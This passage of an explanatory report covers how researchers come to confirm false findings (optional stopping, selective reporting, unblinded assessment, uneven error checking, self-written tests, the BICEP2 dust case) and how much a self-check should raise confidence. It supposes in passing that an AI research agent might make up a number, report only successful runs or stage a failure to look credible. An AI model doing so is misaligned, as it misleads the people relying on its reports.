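Skilled choice could explain the whole gap only if none of the 35 findings outsiders picked was a real effect large enough to detect. If one finding in ten were such an effect and outsiders chose at random, they would pick none about 2.5% of the time. Outsiders don't choose at random, and some may be good at spotting weak results. Forecasters in several earlier projects predicted fairly well which findings would replicate, although the 31 who traded on the outcomes in *Many Labs 5* did poorly. Skilled choice probably explains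 some of the gap in priming, but it would have to be almost perfect to explain all of it.

Unpublished failures also don't fully explain the original teams' record. If priming has no effect, an honest test would still appear to confirm it 2.5% of the time, so 12 successes would take about 480 attempts, and only 18 are on record. Questionable research practices would greatly reduce the number needed. Kunert cites simulations in which stopping data collection as soon as the result is significant raises the false-positive rate from 5% to between 22% and 29%. If half of those false positives went in the predicted direction, 12 successes would take roughly 80 to 110 attempts. So bias can explain the original teams' record, but probably only if they both left failures unpublished and used questionable practices in some of the studies they published.

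### Outsiders make mistakes too

So far the comparison has treated an outsider's failure to replicate a result as a fair test of that result. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) measured how often outsiders go wrong when the right answer is known. They asked 85 teams to reproduce the numbers in a 2014 article on immigration and public support for social policy, using the same data. Two of the organisers had already reproduced the results, so any other answer was an error. Every team that completed the tasks would become a co-author whatever it found, so there was no reward for failing.

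Of the 85 teams, 39 were randomly chosen to receive the article and its code, and the other 46 received only a description of the methods and the results, without numbers. Teams with the code reached the same direction and statistical significance as the original for 95.7% of the numbers, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. Teams with the code came within 1% of the original value for 76.9% of the numbers, and teams without it for 48.1%. Only 14 teams came within 1% on every number, and all of them had the code.

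Some of the errors were slips, such as swapping the 1996 and 2006 surveys, forgetting a variable or pasting the wrong results into the answer sheet. More often, a team made a defensible choice that differed from the original one. For instance, the original authors counted survey respondents who helped in a family business as working part-time, while some teams counted them as unemployed or outside the labour force. A reader who saw only the mismatch might have blamed the original study.

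Breznau and colleagues calculated that at a success rate of 92.5%, the average for the two groups, it takes at least three independent attempts for the majority to be right 95% of the time. This assumes that attempts fail independently, which is not always true. In the first attempt to replicate verbal overshadowing, 31 laboratories were already collecting data when somebody noticed that the approved protocol had the timing wrong. The effect did not appear with that protocol, but it did appear after the organisers corrected the timing. If nobody had noticed, 31 laboratories would have seemed to refute a real effect because of one shared error.

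A reproduction is the simplest check, and outsiders who run a new experiment have more ways to go wrong. The difference between the two groups also shows that some of the original team's apparent skill is information missing from its article. An AI research agent's experiments are often mostly code, so its operator could give outsiders most of that information by publishing the code and settings.

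### How much of the gap is bias?

Bias probably explains most of the 67-point gap in social priming. If outside teams made errors at the rate Breznau and colleagues found, they would spoil about one sound replication in ten, which is too few to turn a record like the original teams' into 0 out of 52. No one has shown that skill or expert advice makes a priming effect appear. The main uncertainty is how much of the gap comes from the choice of findings to replicate.

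Ordinary mistakes, however, could explain a good part of the 17-point gap in education. If outsiders spoil 10.7% of the replications that should succeed, which is the error rate of the teams without code, and original teams spoil none, then the outsiders' 54% success rate corresponds to a true rate of about 60%. The gap to the original teams' 70.6% would shrink to about 10 points. Bias and the choice of findings would together account for those 10 points, so on these assumptions bias explains at most about 60% of the 17-point gap, and possibly much less. This estimate is only illustrative, because the error rate comes from a different task and original teams make mistakes too.

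A better estimate would require original teams and outsiders to try to replicate the same findings under the same preregistered plan and to publish every result. Four laboratories tried something close to this with their own new discoveries, but the journal later retracted their paper.

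## How do honest researchers come to confirm false findings?

Honest researchers can produce the bias behind these gaps. A researcher who hopes for a result makes dozens of small decisions along the way, and each can look reasonable on its own. *The hidden side of animal cognition research* describes a survey of about 210 scientists who study animal minds. More than three quarters said they sometimes or often hope for one result over another, yet 84% said they could often or always set their biases aside and run a fair test. A sincere researcher can reach a false finding and then confirm it in at least six ways, and repeating the experiment removes only some of them.

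### Flexible analysis and optional stopping

Researchers often look at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Suppose someone tests a useless treatment on two groups of 20 people, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise adds ten people to each group and tests again. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated this in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) and found that the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 7.7%.

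In 1,000 such experiments, about 50 will be significant at the first look. If every researcher continued regardless, about 50 would also be significant at the second. The two looks share most of their data, so some experiments are significant at both; a false positive rate of 7.7% implies about 23. That leaves 50 + 50 − 23 = 77 false positives. The extra 27 would no longer have been significant with ten more people per group, but the researchers had already stopped.

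The more often researchers test their data as they collect it, the more likely they are to get a false positive. A researcher who starts with ten people per group and tests after every further pair, up to 50 per group, can test 41 times. If those tests were independent, at least one would give a false positive 88% of the time. Because the tests use heavily overlapping data, the simulated rate is lower, at 22.1%. Testing after every ten additions instead gives 14.3%. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated 12 ways of pushing a result to significance and found that checking after every participant raised the false-positive rate noticeably even when the researcher began with a large sample.

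Researchers choose which data to discard as well as when to stop collecting it. Simmons and colleagues found that about 30 psychology articles used cut-offs from one second to five for discarding a reaction time as too slow. None of these is wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one gives the better result. The simulations also combined four common choices: which of two outcome measures to use, whether to add ten more people per group, whether to adjust for gender, and whether to drop one of three conditions. Together these choices produced a false positive 60.7% of the time.

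Simmons and colleagues showed how little dishonesty it takes to produce a false finding. They ran a real experiment in which students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who heard another song, a statistically significant difference. The short report of the experiment left out a third song and 14 other students. It also didn't mention that the team had checked the results after about every ten participants, or that the difference was significant only after they adjusted for the age of each student's father.

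Simmons and colleagues presented the Beatles experiment as a conceptual replication of an earlier study, which had "shown" that a children's song makes people feel older. A second study of that kind gives little protection against false findings. If a team again tests after every pair of participants, it will confirm a useless treatment about 11% of the time (half of 22%), compared with 2.5% for an honest repeat. The team can get back to 2.5% without outside help by repeating its first study exactly, with the same sample size, exclusions and adjustments. Simmons and colleagues want reviewers who doubt an author's choices to demand such a repeat.

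It is less clear how much damage such choices do in practice. *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* (Head, Holman and colleagues, 2015) searched the text of published papers for signs of them and concluded that the practice is widespread. But its influence is probably weak compared with the real effects under study, so it probably doesn't overturn the conclusions of most meta-analyses. That is somewhat reassuring about the average across many studies, but much less so about one team's new finding, where there may be no real effect to outweigh the influence of these choices.

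### Reporting only what worked

A researcher who fixes every analysis in advance can still mislead readers by leaving some of them out. Picking the best of several outcome measures raises the false-positive rate, just as picking the best of six useless wordings did in the planning experiment. In simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt, the rate reaches roughly 40% with ten unrelated measures. It is about 22% if only differences in the predicted direction count.

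Researchers often report outcomes selectively and don't seem to think badly of it. In a survey that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60% of psychologists admitted to leaving out outcome measures, and they rated it the easiest questionable practice to defend. Medicine has stricter rules, with protocols that name the outcomes in advance, but one analysis found major changes to those outcomes in 46.8% of publications. Another study compared doctoral dissertations with the journal articles based on them. Several authors had added conditions to their hypotheses before publication (X relates to Y *if we control for Z*), and more of their results had become significant.

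A second run protects against this only if readers would hear about it even if it failed. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, finding an effect that isn't real and then confirming it takes 80 attempts in total on average. Few human teams have the patience for that, but a computer program could run 80 experiments overnight. Simmons and colleagues concede that their disclosure rules would not reveal experiments that a team never mentions. A complete record of every experiment the team started would reveal them.

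### Expectations that shape the measurement

Flexible analysis and selective reporting both present chance patterns as findings, so testing those findings on new data under a fixed plan will usually expose them as false. Errors caused by an observer's expectations are harder to catch this way, because the expectations can produce the same difference every time the study is repeated.

*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic demonstration with ordinary rats. Experimenters assigned the rats to students at random, but told some students that their rats were bred to be good at solving mazes and others that theirs were bred to be bad at it. The students with the supposedly gifted rats recorded better performances. They may have misjudged what they saw or handled their rats differently, and either would happen again if the experiment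 were repeated.

Researchers usually measure this bias by comparing blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment a subject received, with assessors who do. In three reviews, Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected clinical trials in which both kinds of assessor had judged the same patients. According to Holman and colleagues, the reviews found that knowing the treatment exaggerated its benefit by 27%, 36% and 68%. The 68% figure comes from rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives that result as 0.23 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.06 to 0.40).

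Holman and colleagues looked for the same bias in evolutionary biology, where blinding is rare. They matched 83 blinded experiments with 83 similar unblinded ones, and extracted the effects without knowing which was which. The unblinded study had the larger effect in 63% of the pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27% larger on average. But different teams had done the two studies in each pair, and the unblinded studies also tended to be smaller. Across thousands of other papers, those without blinding reported a higher share of significant results, but their exact p-values (the probabilities that significance tests produce) were not clearly lower. For medical research on animals, *Reporting animal research*, which explains a widely used set of reporting guidelines, puts the inflation from missing safeguards such as randomisation and blinding at up to 30–45%.

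The largest recent test of blinding in medicine found no clear difference between the results of blinded and unblinded trials. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments within 142 meta-analyses. It divided the odds ratio in unblinded trials by the odds ratio in blinded ones, arranged so that a value below 1 means the treatment looked better in unblinded trials. For outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, the value was 1.01, with an uncertainty range from 0.86 to 1.18.

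Two later reviews, however, estimated that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) obtained a ratio of 0.86 from trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) obtained 0.69 for subjective outcomes. At 0.69, a treatment that cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20% according to blinded assessors would seem to cut them by 45% according to unblinded ones.

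Comparisons within a trial deserve more weight here because the patients are the same and little differs except what the assessor knows. Separate trials can differ in many other ways that hide a bias or look like one. Moustgaard and colleagues also had to count trials with unclear reporting as unblinded, which would dilute any difference. They still advise researchers to keep blinding. The bias is probably real for measurements that involve judgement, but nobody can say with much confidence how large it usually is.

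If the same people measure the same groups with the same expectations, a second run will reproduce the bias, and their first success may have strengthened those expectations. A colleague in the same lab can remedy this by replacing the treatment labels with codes, so no outsiders are needed.

### Checking the unwelcome results harder

Researchers search for a mistake when a result looks wrong but write the result up when it looks right. Errors that favor the hypothesis therefore survive more often than errors that count against it, even if researchers make both kinds equally often and correct every error they find.

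Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The applicants did a programming task in which it was easy to make a certain simple mistake. Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether the mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result, and applicants were almost 20% more likely to notice it when the result was unexpected. For example, if applicants caught 50% of the mistakes that led to expected results, they would catch about 60% of those that led to unexpected ones. Out of 100 mistakes of each kind, about 50 and 40 would then remain, so about 56% of the remaining mistakes would favour the expected answer.

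That is a modest tilt, but the applicants had no theory of their own to protect and every reason to look careful. Among working scientists the tilt may be stronger. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* repeats a figure from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who counted recording errors in several psychology studies and found that two thirds of the errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. Uneven checking may not explain all of this, since expectation may also have influenced which errors the observers made. Bakker and Wicherts recalculated published statistics in psychology and found that about 18% were wrong. The blog post *More bad news* (2011) quotes them as finding that around 15% of articles had at least one error that changed whether a result was significant, often in line with what the researchers expected. They requested the raw data behind the articles with errors,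 and only 24% of authors shared it.

Even a researcher with no preference about the result would end up with misleading errors. *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* points out that a bug that crashes a program or gives an absurd answer rarely lasts until publication. The bugs that last produce believable output, such as a data table shifted by one row, which pairs each measurement with the wrong person.

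Researchers make plenty of mistakes for this filter to act on. Breznau and colleagues found that 24 of the 85 teams that reproduced the immigration article made 29 unintended mistakes, nearly all in code. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* recounts how outsiders found a mistake of this kind, in the code for one variable, in an influential study of school deworming programmes. After they corrected it, one of the study's most novel findings, that infection rates were lower in untreated schools 3–6 kilometres from treated ones, no longer held.

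Rerunning a program repeats any bug in it, even on new data. It helps to have a second analyst write the code from scratch without seeing the first answer. This analyst can belong to the same team, as *Internal replication of computational workflows* recommends.

### Tests that the maker wrote

The next mechanism is clearest in evaluations of teaching programmes, where researchers often write the test used to judge whether their own programme worked. The comparison by Wolf, Morrison and colleagues found larger reported effects when developers commissioned the evaluation, but who wrote the test questions also matters.

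*Making Sense of Effect Sizes* (Wolf and Harbatkin, 2023) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse to compare tests made by people who might have a stake in a programme with independent tests. Some studies used both, with the same pupils, teaching and researchers, so only the test differed. In those studies, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations larger on the tests made by interested parties. That is a big difference in education, where a whole programme may have a smaller effect.

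There are several candidate reasons, and they don't all count against the researchers:

- Independent tests may be too broad. If a programme teaches 20 science words, a national reading test will hardly register it, even though the pupils did learn the words.
- Researchers may write or choose the questions that their programme is most likely to affect.
- Teachers may coach pupils for the test without meaning to, for example by using the exact phrases that appear in it.
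- Studies with home-made tests may differ in other ways, such as quality, the kind of pupils, or how faithfully teachers followed the programme.

Wolf and Harbatkin found little support for the last of these explanations. They also found that the two kinds of test overlap only slightly in what they measure, which fits the other three.

Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, tried to separate the explanations by looking at pupils' answers to individual questions, covering 54 outcomes from 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations on independent tests and 0.14 higher on the researchers' own tests. If independent tests fit poorly because only a few of their questions are relevant, effects should vary most from question to question on those tests, and greater variation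 should go with small overall effects. If researchers pick questions they expect to show an effect, but guess imperfectly, effects should vary most on their own tests, and greater variation should go with large overall effects.

The data fit the second pattern. Effects varied twice as much between questions on the researchers' tests as on the other kind, and more uneven tests showed larger effects. In one literacy programme, a single vocabulary word, "settle", showed an effect of over three standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for the whole test. The programme reportedly hadn't taught the word directly, so plain coaching can't explain that effect. But accounting for unevenness reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained. Few of the trials had used both kinds of test, so Gilbert and Soland were mostly comparing different programmes.

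Whether the larger effect is an error depends on the claim. Pupils who score well on the 20 words they studied do know those words, and the finding becomes false only when somebody describes it as better vocabulary or reading. Repeating the study with the same test cannot reveal this error, because it will produce the large effect again, and with more pupils the result will look more certain. The obvious check is a test written by somebody with no stake in the programme, provided that it covers what the programme is meant to improve.

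### BICEP2 and the galactic dust

In March 2014, the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced what seemed to be one of the great discoveries in cosmology. Many physicists think that the universe expanded enormously in its first fraction of a second, a process they call inflation. Inflation should have produced gravitational waves, which should have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. BICEP2 had found swirls of this kind. The team estimated the strength of the waves, which cosmologists express as a number called *r*, at 0.20. It calculated that *r* differed from zero by seven standard deviations, which made chance an extremely unlikely explanation.

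The team had tried hard to find errors in its result. It split three years of data in half in 14 ways, for example by time or by group of detectors, then made a map from each half and subtracted one from the other. A real pattern on the sky appears in both halves and cancels out, while many instrument faults affect one half more than the other and leave a difference. The subtractions left nothing significant. The pattern also matched data from the team's earlier telescope, BICEP1, and early data from its newer one, the Keck Array.

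All of these checks tested whether the swirls were really on the sky, and they were. But dust grains in our own galaxy line up with its magnetic field and give off polarised light, which can form the same swirls. Dust appears in both halves of the data and cancels just as a signal from the early universe would. Observing at several frequencies can tell the two apart, because dust shines more strongly at higher ones. BICEP2 observed at only one, 150 gigahertz, and the BICEP1 data at a lower frequency were too noisy to settle whether the signal was dust. The team therefore relied on models, which predicted far too little dust to explain the signal. Good measurements of the dust's polarisation in that part of the sky were not yet public, and for one model the team had used a map from a conference slide.

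The European satellite Planck had measured the sky at higher frequencies, including 353 gigahertz, where dust dominates. In September 2014 its scientists reported that dust in BICEP2's patch of sky could produce a signal about as strong as the one BICEP2 had seen. The two teams then combined their data, and in early 2015 they reported no significant evidence of gravitational waves, concluding only that *r* was probably below 0.12.

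More observations with BICEP2 would have made the false conclusion look stronger. Every internal check relied on the same mistaken assumption about dust, much as every check in the invented planning experiment relied on the same marking program. Correcting the error required measurements that would come out differently if the pattern was dust. It did not strictly require new people, since the original team took part in the joint analysis and later added other frequencies to its own telescopes.

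### Matching the check to the error

A team can guard against several of these mechanisms by itself, for instance through preregistration or blinding, but a second run without such safeguards does little against most of them.

| How the false finding arises | Does a second run by the same team remove it? | Check that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible analysis and optional stopping | Only if the team repeats its first plan exactly | New data, with the sample size and analysis fixed beforehand |
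| Reporting only what worked | Only if the team would have reported a failure | A complete record of every experiment and measure |
| Expectations that shape the measurement | No, if the assessors still know the groups | Measurement by someone who cannot tell the groups apart |
| Checking unwelcome results harder | No, if the team reuses its code | Code that a second analyst writes without seeing the first answer |
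| A test that the maker wrote | No, if the team uses the same test | A relevant test by someone with no stake in the result |
| A shared instrument or assumption | No, and more data make the error look more certain | A different kind of measurement that can separate the rival explanations |

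## How much should a confirmation raise confidence in a finding?

A second run by the same team leaves most of these errors in place, but it is still some evidence that the finding is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a way to calculate how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a finding is true divided by the probability that it is false:

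odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives the agent's claim about planning a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1. Another laboratory then runs a replication with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate. (The 5% is a round figure that covers the 2.5% from chance alone and leaves some room for mistakes.) A successful replication has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds from 1 to 18 and the probability to 18 / 19, or about 95%. A failed replication has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the probability to about 10%.

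The same pass would raise the probability of a claim that started at 1% to only about 15%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a more extreme example, in which a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia and about ten really have one. A significant result in a study with 60% power raises the probability of a link 12-fold, but only to about 0.12%. An AI research agent that tries thousands of ideas and reports the ones that worked is in a similar position.

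### Checkers that may confirm anything

The ratio of 18 assumes that the checker reports what the data show. Ioannidis's model of published research drops that assumption by including a bias term, the share of analyses that would not have produced a finding but that researchers report as one anyway. For a check, the equivalent is the probability *b* that the checker confirms the finding regardless of the data. *b* can be large even if nobody cheats. For example, a marking program that rewards long answers will confirm that planning helps whether or not it does.

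A true finding passes if the bias operates, or if the bias is absent and the data show the effect. A false finding passes if the bias operates, or if it is absent and chance produces a difference. The pass rates are therefore:

- for true findings, *b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1*b*
- for false findings, *b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.95*b*

If *b* is 0.3, true findings pass 93% of the time and false ones 33.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 2.8, so a pass raises confidence in a finding from 50% to about 74% instead of 95%. Bias makes little difference to true findings, because most would have passed anyway, but it lets almost seven times as many false ones pass. Even a small bias of *b* = 0.05 roughly halves the ratio, from 18 to 9.3.

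A failed self-check, however, should lower confidence in a finding as much as a failed independent check. A self-check can fail only when the bias is absent, so true findings fail at a rate of (1 − *b*) × 0.1 and false ones at (1 − *b*) × 0.95. The factor (1 − *b*) cancels in the ratio of these rates, which is 0.105, the same as for an independent check. The original model has this property too. Its table of outcomes, which Ioannidis (2022) reprinted in a *Correction* to restore a missing bracket, includes the factor for the absence of bias in both cells for failures.

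| Belief before the check | After an independent pass | After a self-check pass (*b* = 0.3) | After either one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 24% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 74% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | 92% | 30% |

When an agent reports that its own check failed to confirm a finding, a reader should take the report as seriously as one from another laboratory. Such reports will be rarer, because the biased check catches only 66.5% of false findings, while the independent one catches 95%. This assumes that the agent's bias only favors confirmation. An agent biased toward abandoning a line of work might reject a true finding. Ioannidis calls this reverse bias and considers it less common.

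### Three passes from the same checker

Three independent passes give a likelihood ratio of 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832, which raises a 50% belief to above 99.9%. The value of three passed self-checks depends on whether the bias operates separately in each run. If each run had its own 30% chance of bias, the ratio would be about 21, slightly better than one independent pass. But a marking program that rewards length in the first run will also reward it in the second and third. If the same bias affects every run, the probability of three passes is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.81 for a true finding and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05³ = 0.30 for a false one. The ratio is then about 2.7, no better than the 2.8 from a single self-check.

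The extra runs rule out chance, which was never the main danger. However many runs the checker adds, a false finding passes all of them with probability at least *b*, so a true finding is at most 1/*b* times as likely to pass as a false one. With *b* = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, enough to raise confidence from 50% to 77%. Raising it from 50% to 95% through self-checks alone would require *b* to be below about 5%.

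Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to this ceiling in the debate about published research. They argued that the model prevents any study, even a meta-analysis, from providing more than modest evidence, which makes the argument partly circular. In his reply, Ioannidis (2007) called the ceiling a useful feature. It implies that a finding cannot become more likely true than false until the bias is smaller than the odds the finding started with.

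How much a very strong result should raise confidence depends on the kind of bias that might be present. A researcher who stops collecting data at a favourable moment can push a result just past the 5% threshold, but will hardly ever produce a one-in-a-billion result that way. Such a strong result is therefore good evidence that something other than optional stopping produced it, and a fixed ceiling on confidence is too pessimistic in this case. But a faulty instrument or assumption can produce a result of any strength, as happened when the BICEP2 team mistook galactic dust for a sign of primordial gravitational waves.

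The ratio starts to fall after enough unanimous passes. When *b* is 0.3, ten passes in a row have a ratio of only 1.8, because an unbiased check with 90% power would pass a true finding ten times in a row only 35% of the time, while a biased check would always pass it. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police line-ups. They estimated from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that witnesses at those line-ups pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000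 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

In this model, two passes and a failure are much stronger evidence for a finding than three passes. Since the bias always produces a pass, a single failure shows that the bias was absent and did not cause the two passes. The ratio for the three runs is then 18 × 18 × 0.105, or about 34. Real biases rarely produce a pass every time, and an agent could stage a failure if readers rewarded mixed records, so nobody should take the 34 literally. But it is a good reason to ask for the full record of runs instead of a statement that every check passed.

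Replication raises confidence much more when bias is absent. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) responded to Ioannidis in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They considered ten studies of the same claim, with odds of one to ten that it is true. If each study has 80% power, their formula gives the claim a probability of about 20% when at least one study is significant and 90% when at least three are. With 20% power, the probability when at least three are significant is 74%, so replications that are too small raise confidence less.

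Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that their calculation leaves out bias. If there is a 30% chance that one shared bias decides all ten studies, three or more significant results bring the probability that the finding is true to only about 25%, rather than the 90% calculated without bias. Ten laboratories could easily share such a bias if they all downloaded the same faulty marking program.

### Counting correlated checkers

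Most groups of checkers fall somewhere between full independence and a completely shared bias. Statisticians describe the overlap by the correlation *r* between the checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Suppose *n* checkers each estimate the size of an effect. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation) by *n*. If every pair of checkers has the same correlation, averaging divides it only by

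effective number of checks = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten checkers with a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones.

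For the three self-checks with a shared bias of 0.3, the errors of any two runs have a correlation of about 0.85 when the finding is false. The formula then gives an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.85), or about 1.1, which agrees with the earlier result that three passes are worth about as much as one. Correlation can also greatly reduce the effective number for a panel of AI systems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges.

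The effective number can be misleading when the shared error is rare. If *b* is only 1%, the errors of two runs have a correlation of about 0.16, and three runs count as 2.3 independent ones. A single pass has a ratio of about 15, so 2.3 independent passes would give nearly 500. The actual ratio for three passes is 72, because the same fault makes all three runs pass a false finding one time in a hundred. The formula describes the precision of an average and can greatly overstate how much unanimous agreement should raise confidence. A low correlation therefore doesn't protect against a rare error that all the runs share.

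### Estimating the bias from real counts

The value of 0.3 for *b* is illustrative, but it seems plausible given the education figures. If bias explains the whole gap between the outsiders' 54% and the original teams' 70.6%, it turned 16.6 of every 46 failures into passes, which makes *b* about 0.36. Allowing for outsiders' mistakes, as in the earlier estimate, reduces *b* to about 0.25. With *b* in this range, the ratio for a self-confirmation is between 2.4 and 3.2. If original teams also choose stronger findings to repeat, *b* is lower and the ratio is higher.

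Social priming gives a much worse figure. Suppose that none of the effects Mac Giolla and colleagues reviewed exists, as the outsiders' 0 successes in 52 attempts suggest. Then the original teams, who succeeded in 12 of 18 attempts, confirmed false findings 67% of the time. Even if they would have confirmed every true finding, a success would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.67, or 1.5, and would raise 50% confidence in a finding to 60%. The value of *b* that fits is about 0.65.

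That estimate rests on only 18 replications. A true rate anywhere from about 44% to 84% would fit the count, which puts the maximum ratio between 1.2 and 2.3. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the review's 70 replications came from only 38 studies, so some share authors, methods and possibly mistakes.

The assumption that every effect is null matters more. Some of the findings that only the original teams repeated could be real. Suppose half of the 18 replications tested real effects and the teams confirmed 90% of those. About eight of the 12 successes would then be correct, and the other four would come from the nine tests of effects that don't exist. The ratio would be about 2.1, or about 4.5 if two thirds of the replications tested real effects. A same-team success would be weak evidence in both cases, but the limit of 1.5 applies only if priming doesn't work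 at all.

Independent successes would carry far more weight. A record of 0 out of 52 is hard to reconcile with a false confirmation rate above about 5.6%. If outside teams would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a success by one of them is at least 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it isn't. Mac Giolla and colleagues reach a similar position without the arithmetic, following the psychologist Simons, who argued that repeating one's own study is suitable for providing initial evidence but that only independent replication can verify an effect. The model supports this for successes, but in it a team's report of its own failure counts as much as an outsider's.

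In all these estimates, a finding is either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that the original model makes the same assumption. If a teaching programme has a real effect half as large as its developers reported, it would be misleading to call a successful replication either correct or a false confirmation.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

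Philosophers have debated a more general version of this problem. The *variety-of-evidence thesis* holds that, other things being equal, a hypothesis gains more support from varied evidence than from similar evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this seemingly obvious thesis can fail, and developed the argument in a 2003 book.

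In one model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the truth. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive result 20% of the time. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the instruments test for an outcome that is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false. Two positive results from one instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, but one positive result from each of two separate instruments raises it only to 77%.

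The single instrument does better because a randomiser would give two positive results only 4% of the time, so agreement suggests that the instrument is reliable. Two instruments do better only if the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomiser gives a negative result, is below one half. In the example, it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replied that unreliable sources in science seldom give random answers. If a researcher computes the same correlation twice from the same data, the second answer will match the first, even if the correlation is not evidence of causation. His other example is OPERA, the experiment that in 2011 seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a constant fault somewhere in the equipment, so an identical rerun with the same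 result would not have impressed them. Another experiment, ICARUS, could offer better evidence because it used a different detector on the same neutrino beam. The fault turned out to be in OPERA's detector.

Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source always favours the hypothesis or always opposes it. In this model, a second report from the same source adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice. He found that when sources are only partly independent, a little more independence can weaken the support, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. This exception also depends on how the model measures partial independence.

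Both models can apply to an AI research agent. If an agent makes up a number because a calculation failed, it may well make up a different one next time, so agreement between two runs is informative. But if its code contains a bug, both runs will contain the same bug. The mistakes in the previous section that survived repetition were mostly of the second kind, so Claveau's model fits them better.

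*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper by Claveau and Grenier, found exceptions even for sources that are probably reliable. It considered hypotheses that make several predictions, so reports can differ in which prediction they test as well as in which source they come from. In one example, a source has a 75% chance of being reliable, and each prediction comes true 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, about a different prediction, lowers it to 67%.

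The drop makes sense because each prediction would probably fail even if the hypothesis were true. Two successes are therefore surprising, and a source biased towards the hypothesis explains them better than luck does. This may apply to a team that publishes repeated conceptual replications of its own idea, which would fit Kunert's finding that such replications don't predict whether outsiders can replicate the result. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is only a rule of thumb. But they prove that, all else being equal, two sources whose reliability is fully independent always provide more support than two whose reliability is fully shared.

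In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes make both kinds of source more realistic. In their model, an unbiased study still makes chance errors, and a biased one, such as a drug trial influenced by its sponsor, can still report a negative result. Repeating the same set-up is better than using a different one if and only if a positive result from a biased study is stronger evidence than one from an unbiased study. The probability that the study is biased does not affect which option is better.

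If an unbiased check is 18 times as likely to confirm a true finding as a false one, repeating a biased checker's check is the better choice only if that checker passes fewer than one in 18 false findings, even if it confirms every true one. If the social priming effects are null, the original teams wrongly confirmed them in 12 out of 18 checks.

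## What goes wrong when AI agents do research?

The estimates of bias so far come from human teams. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found most of the same mechanisms in AI research agents, though some take a different form. Many of these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their error rates go out of date faster than their explanations of the errors.

### Flexible analysis, with and without pressure

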